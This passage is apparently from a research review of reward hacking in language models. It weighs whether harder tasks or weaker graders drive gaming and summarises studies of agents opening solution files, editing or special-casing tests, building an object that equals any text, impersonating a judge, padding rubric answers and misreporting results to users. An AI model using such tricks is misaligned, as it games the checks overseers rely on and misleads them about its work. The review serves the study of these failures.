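| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
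| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 | 24.9 |

Thirteen increases out of thirteen would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001 on a sign test), and the pooled difference between the standard and hard versions is also significant (p < 0.0001 on Fisher's exact test). The increases for models that hardly ever gamed the standard versions are not significant on their own. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, but the 0% result on the standard tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

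A harder task is usually a longer one, and a longer task offers more chances to cheat. Suppose that a model is equally likely to start gaming at every tool call, however hard the task is. If a share $h$ of its 12-call runs contain gaming, the share among 23-call runs is

$$1-(1-h)^{23/12}.$$

The formula predicts 21.4% for o3, more than the 19.6% that Thaman measured. For the seven models that gamed the standard versions most, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet down the table, it predicts an average of 14.8%, compared with a measured average of 14.5%. Extra length could therefore account for their entire increase.

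It doesn't account for the other six, whose predicted average is 0.9% and measured average is 3.0%. The calculation is rough because it treats the two medians as the lengths of all runs and ignores that a gamed run may end early. Still, it makes o3's jump of nearly eight points weak evidence about difficulty. The small increases among the models that rarely cheat are harder to dismiss, though the samples are too small to establish any one of them.

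The hard versions also changed more than the amount of work. A tighter time limit legitimately makes a task harder by lowering the solve rate, but it might also encourage corner-cutting even though the problem itself is no more difficult. Thaman measured difficulty in tool calls, but comparing expected rewards requires solve rates.

The additional hidden checks also made the grader stronger, which should discourage gaming if the models expect such checks. The additional decoys, however, may have increased the amount of gaming detected. Thaman's appendix groups decoys with cached answers and other material that a model should not use, so more decoys could have given the detection rules more to flag.

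Gaming varied far more with the choice of model than with task difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 13.9% of standard tasks, more than three times the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 gamed hard ones. The models share an architecture and pretraining data. They also completed about the same share of tasks correctly (81.2% and 77.8%), so the gap has little to do with how hard the tasks were for them. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. Their training pipelines differ in other ways too, so Thaman treats the link between reinforcement learning and gaming as an association.

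### Steps that the agent cannot check

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step depends on the previous step's output. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A constant chance of gaming at each step would have produced a smooth rise.

Thaman's explanation is that step five is the first one the agent cannot check. In the earlier steps, it can confirm that a file has the right format or that the records add up. At step five, the grader tests the work on data the agent never sees. In the data pipeline, for instance, the grader recomputes the trained model's accuracy on hidden examples. An agent that cannot tell whether its honest work is good enough may be more likely to take a shortcut.

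This is plausible, but it doesn't follow directly from the claim about difficulty, because hidden data makes honest success less certain but also makes a fake less likely to pass. Chains built from much simpler tasks, which have no such step, showed a similar rise at lower rates (2.3% at length five, compared with 8.1%), so length probably contributes as well. Each model ran only five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all models, so the 8.1% represents about five gamed chains, which is little evidence for a theory about the shape of a curve.

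### Removing the exploits

In another experiment, Thaman kept the tasks the same and hardened the environment. Without hardening, models gamed 6.5% of runs. Removing files that the task did not require reduced this to 4.1%, randomising file names and intermediate outputs to 5.2%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and moving the grader out of reach behind strict format checks to 3.8%. All four measures together reduced it to 0.8%.

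The drop agrees with the prediction that a stronger grader reduces gaming, although part of it is automatic, since a model cannot copy answers from a file that no longer exists. The success rate is more informative, and it barely changed (83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after), so the models had not been relying on exploits to get correct results. When Thaman removed the index file from the log task, o3 solved the task honestly. In that case, gaming had saved effort on a task the model could already do. Other gamed runs, like the one with the invented accuracy figures, had already failed the recomputation, so preventing them did not lower the success rate.

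### Games with planted exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect their use without a judge. The model plays by calling tools and can also browse a set of folders. One exploit is a file containing the solution, and the other is a bug in the game's source code, which the model can read. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word using hints about each guess, the bug completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the bug lets the player swap any two adjacent tiles.

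The researchers set five levels of difficulty in each game and kept the exploits the same. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi they went from three disks to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In the 15-puzzle they increased the initial shuffle from 5 to 50 random moves. GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played every game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 games. For most combinations of model and game, gaming rose steadily with difficulty. Ten games is a small sample (the standard error of a 50% rate is 16 points), so the repeated upward trend is more convincing than any single rate.

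Wordle is useful because allowing fewer guesses makes the game harder without making the secret word harder. Opening files doesn't use up a guess, so a player with two guesses has no more opportunity to look for the answer than a player with six. The game is harder only because the limit makes an honest win unlikely. In one game with two guesses, the model read the source code, remarked on the limit, found the bug, said it would exploit it, and then opened the answer file as well.

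The objection that the experiment counts mistakes as gaming is stronger for the other two games. A taller tower takes many more moves, and a model that loses track of the disks may put a large one on a small one by accident. The program would record that as gaming, so the measured rate could rise with difficulty even if no model was trying to cheat. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak player could trigger a bug by accident, but they cite reasoning in which models describe the flaw before using it. They also cite runs of ten Wordle games with a solution file, in which a model that had opened the file once almost always did so again. A model wouldn't open a file by misjudging a move, but it might open one out of curiosity without meaning to cheat, and the game's instructions did not forbid it.

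When the researchers forbade exploits and unintended behavior, every model gamed less, but some gaming continued. Raising the stakes had little effect, though Claude and Gemini gamed less when the prompt added rewards and punishments or threatened them with replacement. Comparing expected rewards gives no reason to expect more gaming at higher stakes, since a bigger prize also makes an honest win more valuable.

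Another experiment kept the difficulty of Wordle fixed and made the exploit harder. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the model where the solution file was. At the next levels, the file was in the home folder, then one folder down, then two, then among many more decoys, and finally encrypted with the key stored elsewhere. Each model played 30 games at each level. Claude, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini gamed less as the file became harder to reach. Qwen and Kimi always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never did otherwise, which may mean they took the directions as an invitation to read it.

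The secret word won the game every time, no matter how deeply the researchers hid it. Hiding it more deeply only made it harder to find. Gaming therefore dropped because the exploit took more effort and was less likely to be found, not because it was less likely to pass.

How often models gamed the reward again did not follow their ability to solve the tasks. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate of wins without gaming the reward, 39.6%, but gamed it in only 9.0% of its runs. Grok 4.1 Fast won 50.7% without gaming the reward and gamed it in 28.5% of its runs. The prediction about difficulty fits changes within one model much better than comparisons between models.

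### Tasks with no honest solution

The extreme case is a task that no honest attempt can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two collections of coding problems so that correct code fails them. The collections are LiveCodeBench, which contains short algorithmic puzzles, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software projects.

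The researchers alter the tests in two ways. A one-off alteration changes the expected answer in a single test. In one puzzle, the function must count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the altered test expects 3 where the description implies 2. A conflicting alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer, so the two tests contradict each other. No correct program can pass the altered tests, so the researchers count every pass as gaming without judging individual cases.

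On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% and o3 passed 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%. These models had instructions not to modify the tests and to stop and report any flawed test. Some edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that detected a test, or that counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that registered as equal to any text.

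The same model passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The honest pass rate is zero in both collections, so difficulty, measured by honest solve rate, cannot explain the gap between 76% and 2.9%. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the researchers gave models more tools for them. Either difference might matter. *ImpossibleBench* shows that models often cheat when an honest solution cannot pass. It has no easier setting in which models could choose between the same exploits and a workable honest solution, so it cannot show how cheating changes with difficulty.

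Several researchers repeated the test in late 2026. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench version. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Every pass came from a special case, such as an extra line that checks for the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer needed to pass.

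A single special case cannot satisfy two tests that contradict each other, so a conflicting task requires a more elaborate trick, like the object that compares equal to everything. Sonnet's exploit rate fell from 43% on one-off tasks to zero on conflicting ones, while the honest pass rate was zero on both. Burying the Wordle file had a similar effect. Both results suggest that models use an exploit only when it is easy as well as rewarded.

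Training can change a model's gaming rate even when the tasks stay the same. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded gaming. Its gaming rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

### Gaming or confused instructions

When a test contradicts the task description, a model has to choose which to follow. Programmers face this choice too, and sometimes the test is right because the description is out of date. If a model actually interprets the tests as defining the task, then fitting its code to them is an attempt at the task, and *ImpossibleBench* would be measuring a difference of interpretation.

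Pass rates depended on the wording of the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with loosely worded instructions and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the strict wording, o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of a prompt sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked on problems with a faulty test, under a rule against writing code to pass it. The model broke the rule in 4 of 68 cases without the sentence and in 30 of 68 with it. The grader and the problems were the same in both conditions. The model may have learned from the sentence what would be rewarded, or it may have read the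 sentence as permission.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026), which applies theories of human crime to AI models, tests the objection directly. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. It also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

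Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gamed the reward in 240 attempts, and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Among the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed it in 65% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69% each, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

Ozer and Nti then added an instruction saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. With this instruction, no model gamed in any of 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. Without it, the five models that gamed had done so in 88% of the matching attempts. All the models could act honestly, so having no chance of passing honestly was not enough to make them cheat.

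However, the models had not misunderstood the tests. Two judge models read the reasoning behind 467 gamed attempts and agreed that the model had recognised the conflict in 97% of them. In 34%, the model called its own approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether anyone would notice. At most, the models were unsure which instruction took priority.

The models' reports to the user varied. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 gamed attempts, which looks like an open choice between two instructions. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it and implied in about half of its reports that its code followed the specification, which is much harder to attribute to confusion.

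Besides settling the priority, the added instruction told the model not to change its code to fit the test and said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. This gave the model an honest way to succeed. If the model expected credit for a report, gaming no longer had an advantage, so the claim about incentives would also predict less gaming. The same ambiguity affects another experiment in *ImpossibleBench*, in which models could end the task by calling for human help. With that option, GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%.

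Ghosh's experiments help separate these explanations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 of 60 one-off tasks under the basic prompt. With the added sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", it gamed one. This sentence offers no other way to succeed, so a change in expected reward is unlikely to explain the drop. With "This session is recorded", it gamed six. That sentence doesn't indicate whether the test or the description has priority, so a model that sincerely believed the user wanted every test to pass would have no reason to behave differently. Ghosh couldn't tell whether the notices worked by raising the prospect of detection or by reminding the model of a norm, but neither explanation fits a model that was merely confused.

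Sonnet 5.5 gamed 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks but none of Ozer and Nti's, and the reason is unclear. The tasks and prompts differ in several ways, and neither study tested which difference matters.

The objection therefore makes contradictory tests much weaker evidence about difficulty, because they blur the instructions at the same time as they lower the honest pass rate to zero. Thaman's tasks and Roth and colleagues' games have no contradictory tests, so their results don't depend on how a model resolves such a conflict. But their prompts don't specify which files a model may read, which is a milder version of the same problem.

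### Whether failure comes before gaming

If models cheat because honest work isn't succeeding, signs of failure should make gaming more likely. Several experiments support this. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. When Vaid showed agents the honest code of six teammates whose submissions had failed, 14% of the agents gamed the reward, compared with none when there was no earlier work to see.

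Ozer and Nti told some models that they had already failed repeatedly and been criticized for it. Among the three models in the main study that gamed, the rate of gaming rose from 68% to 86%. Under a threat of shutdown, the rate was 67%. This breakdown was exploratory. The test they had planned, which combined the two kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

Ghosh found no such pattern. Half of the gamed runs contained the special case by the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 the model wrote it before running any tests. The number of consecutive failed test runs predicted gaming no better than chance. But these models could read the tests, and a model that detects the contradiction by reading can predict that correct code will fail without running it.

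Ordinary software repairs carry no such sign of their difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in an environment cleared of anything that would reveal the answer. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. The models usually tried to solve the task honestly first, then looked through the project's history for the later fix when they got stuck. Some went on to search the raw storage of the version-control system and then the rest of the disk. Such searches were rare on the easier tasks, and more models searched on the harder ones.

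Gui did not manipulate difficulty, and all the tasks came from a group on which success varied a lot between runs. Some behavior counted as cheating, such as listing the installed software packages, could also be ordinary investigation, and harder problems require more of it. The searches could never succeed, but models kept trying this exploit, probably because they could not know that. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on what its past training rewarded than on what the current grader rewards.

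*Breaking Bad* (2026) measures a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with a task going badly. In a Qwen model, this signal rose before the model gamed tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. A Gemma model showed a smaller rise, and its signal was stronger in gamed runs than in runs where it failed honestly. The Qwen signal also rose on programming problems that had honest solutions and a planted shortcut function. These problems would be the better test because nothing in them contradicts the instructions, but Qwen used the shortcut in only five runs, and Gemma solved the problems without it in preliminary runs.

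## Training against weak and strong rubric graders

If the claim is right, gaming should also fall when the grader gets stronger and the tasks stay the same. Rubric grading is well suited to testing this because researchers can replace the grading model without changing the policy, prompts or rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers again for evaluation, but its grades did not count toward the reward.

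On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. In most of its mistakes, the weak grader gave undeserved credit. It did this in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong grader.

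The two graders look closer in accuracy when judged against human experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 (macro-F1), level with the panel's members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and just under 75 in science. This gap of four to six points on a fixed set of answers became very large in training.

### Credit that the panel rejects

To follow gaming during training, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training marker credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

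$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question newly earns 4 points for the bleeding warning and 3 points for the referral, but the panel unanimously finds no proper warning. That answer's exploitation rate is 4/7, or 57%. The measure probably undercounts exploitation, because a credit is not counted if even one panel member accepts it.

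In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

A rising rate does not by itself prove that the policy is finding new exploits, because the undeserved share of credit also rises if honest progress stops while undeserved credit keeps arriving at the same pace. The reward curves are stronger evidence. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so the policy was earning reward for something other than better answers.

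The same split appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of grading error. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit when the answer included only some of them, such as a bleeding warning without the referral that should accompany it. In 35%, the grader credited a statement that the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

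None of these resembles the lone "{" that the mathematics grader wrongly accepted, and the mix hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have become only as careful as it needed to be to get credit from its grader. Many of these credits are borderline under a strict definition of gaming, since a vague answer can still be an attempt at the question, but the harm to the answers is the same whether or not they count as gaming.

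In another experiment, the researchers put the rubric into the prompt. The panel then gave the untrained policy 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, more than any trained checkpoint scored without seeing the rubric. The model could already meet most of the rubrics' criteria, and much of the difficulty was in guessing what they were. This makes solve rates on rubric tasks harder to interpret than solve rates in mathematics.

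The researchers also used these rubric-guided answers to get a warning sign without the panel. They measured how likely the policy was to produce such answers without the rubric in its prompt, relative to its likelihood with the rubric. This measure followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak.

### An accurate marker with an incomplete rubric

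Training against a stronger grader did not make the policy's answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong grader, panel models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

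The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% went to checking truth or penalising unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers became 2.8 times as long under the strong grader.

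Judges comparing answers without a rubric were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This penalized the style that training had produced and may have exaggerated the reversal. But the instructions were the same for every run, and overall quality in medicine fell by 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader did not improve the rubric.

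Researchers can also make a grader harder to game without making it more accurate. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger check. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

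Their remedy, dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that no criterion counts every time. With about half removed, the stronger model scored 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science late in training than without dropout. Its best score during training changed much less. Dropout mostly slowed the decline in scores, and the grader kept making the same kinds of errors.

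### Which errors a policy can exploit

A panel of models is a stronger grader, but its scores are still judgments that can be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem with their access-control task, in which a program can determine exactly which factors explain each decision. They started with an exact grader and degraded one stage at a time. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a true score of 0.73 before reinforcement learning. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

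| What is wrong with the grader | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Accepts any sufficient list of factors, however padded | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Rewards relevant factors, ignores superfluous ones | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Misreads each factor at random 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each factor at random 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
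| Misreads each factor at random 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Confuses similar factors | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a language model to read the factors | 0.87 |

The policy padded its lists under both graders that ignored superfluous factors. Under the grader that checked only the decision, the policy nearly always got the decision right, so every answer in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

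Heavy random misreading lowered the true score as much as padding did. But the training reward stayed low in the misreading runs (0.46 with 30% misreading), so a developer would notice that something was wrong. Under the grader that accepted padding, the training reward was close to 1.

Training with a grader that lacked one access rule did no clear harm, even though that rule can change the correct decision in a tenth of all 124,416 possible cases. The grader often gave an answer the wrong score but usually ranked two answers correctly. The training method only compares answers within a group, so a mistake that lowers every score in the group equally has no effect.

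Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each grader's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two answers, and noted whether it tended to score too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. On a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the finding that generous graders do more damage is fairly well supported, but the size of the difference is not. The policy can learn to produce the answers that a generous grader overrates, whereas a harsh grader mainly fails to reward good attempts.

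The language-model grader did no harm in its one run, and its selection error was low. GPT-4o-mini's undeserved credits in medicine more closely resemble those from the graders that ignored padding, because longer answers covering more topics could get more undeserved credits.

### Weak in itself, or weak beside the policy

These results don't show what makes a language model a weak grader. It might be easy to game because it marks carelessly, whoever wrote the answer, or because the policy is more capable than it is. If careless marking is the reason, a good grader can stay in use as policies improve. The capability explanation fits better with the Qwen team's view that graders must keep improving along with policies.

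Earlier work studied this question using learned reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that true reward first rose and then fell as a policy was optimised against such a model. They also found that larger reward models were less prone to this, and that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

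Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the relative account a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, and give each a rating like a chess player's. If the ratings are $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for its opponent, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

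In this formula, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The experiments support the relative account less than the formula does. Engels and colleagues had models play four games and measured how skill in each rose with general ability. In a debate game and a simulated escape from an AI company, more capable overseers did better but more capable opponents did not, so the outcome depended mainly on the overseer's ability. In a game where models hid flaws in code, more capable models did better, mostly because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot. None of the models were trained against an overseer, so the games are only an analogy for reinforcement learning.

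In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

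The judge's verdicts then became steadily less accurate. Its reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues say that this problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. To test a weaker judge, they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fifty words. The policy gamed it sooner. Both accounts predict this, because handicapping the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the policy. Distinguishing the accounts would require training different policies under the same judge, but these experiments always started from the same policy.

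Their remedy is a debate version, in which a second copy of the policy criticises each solution before the judge decides. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The judge itself was no better, so a fixed judge can resist a stronger policy if it gets help that improves along with the policy. Such help can also backfire, because the critic learned to win with long-winded criticism that persuaded the judge before the researchers limited its word count.

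### Crossing policies with judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained different policies against different judges to separate the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of the test problems and the larger one 61%. The judges were given the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and replied yes or no.

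Wang measured how far a judge had been fooled by comparing its false-positive rate with the rate at the start:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later has $h = 0.5$. Each run is summarised by the step at which $h$ first reaches 0.5 and by its plateau, the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

The judge's lead over the policy compares the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the policy's solve rate, both in log-odds. If the relative account is right, a judge with a larger lead should resist gaming for at least as long as one with a smaller lead. Wang chose in advance two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead was less accurate.

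| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until half fooled | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge that had the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly. This contradicts the relative account and fits the absolute one.

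The results across all 12 combinations of policy and judge lean the same way. More accurate judges tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The plateau's correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and compatible with zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations extends to zero, so Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the accounts formally.

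The comparisons also varied how hard the task was. The small policy solved only a third of the problems, so if the claim about difficulty is right, it should start fooling the judge sooner. Comparisons of the two policies under the same judge don't clearly support this. The small policy fooled the Qwen 3B judge sooner and to a greater extent, took about twice as long to half-fool the 7B judge, and did about as well as the larger policy against the 1.5B judge. However, $h$ measures only the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, so it would not show that a policy was writing more wrong answers.

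A judge's accuracy also depends partly on the policy it is judging. Each of the four judges that Wang paired with both policies was less accurate on the larger policy's answers. The Llama 3B judge, for example, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time for the small policy and 70% for the larger one. Gupta and Joshi's review reports the same problem on a larger scale, with a grader that caught most wrong answers from weak models but few from strong ones. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall as policies improve, even if the absolute account describes what happens during any one training run.

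The accepted answers in Wang's runs were ordinary wrong solutions, fluently written. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the Qwen 7B judge accepted the policy's total of 31 instead of 41. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, but training did reward plausibility over correctness. Training against a judge never raised a policy's average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points, while training with an answer key raised the larger policy's by 5.4. Under OLMo 1B, the judge with the highest plateau, the small policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

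A judge's size poorly predicts its strength across model families. Against the small policy, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool.

Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. It solved the problems about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and was fooled about as quickly as the Qwen 1.5B judge. This result gives no sign that the size gap mattered, but it does not test the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than the judge.

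### Larger policies under the same grader

The relative account predicts that larger policies will game a fixed grader more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the policy's size and the reward. The Qwen3-VL models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and favored refusals. The next also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The last added a keyword check for things visible in the image. A much larger Qwen model then judged what share of the trained policy's responses gamed the reward.

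| Reward | 2B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Form, reference answer and image keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger policies gamed every version of the reward less. We would expect this from the claim about difficulty, since the task was presumably easier for the larger models, but the relative account predicts the opposite. A bad reward could still harm a large model. After training on form alone, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were worse than before in 55% of cases.

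The keyword check for images was meant to strengthen the grader, but it raised gaming at all four model sizes because a policy can satisfy it by naming objects without examining the image carefully. On chart questions, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, but the task also changed, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

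In the Rubric Dropout experiments, smaller policies received more undeserved credit from the same grader. Late in medical training without dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger model rejected was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47% for the 4-billion and 58% for the 1.7-billion. This might be partly because weaker policies leave more criteria unmet, which gives GPT-4o-mini more chances to credit one wrongly.

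Mahmoud and colleagues found no difference in exploitation by policy size. When they repeated the weak-marker medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, even though the panel rated the larger policies' answers as better. They trained each policy only once.

In contrast to the other results, Arunkumar and colleagues found that a Phi model lost more from training against the grader that accepts padding when it started with a higher score. With a starting score of 0.67, it lost almost nothing compared with training on the exact grader. After more preparatory training had raised the starting score to 0.76, it lost 0.087. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit a grader, and further competence may then mostly help it do the task honestly. None of these experiments follows a single policy through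 both stages.

### Hard and easy problems under different judges

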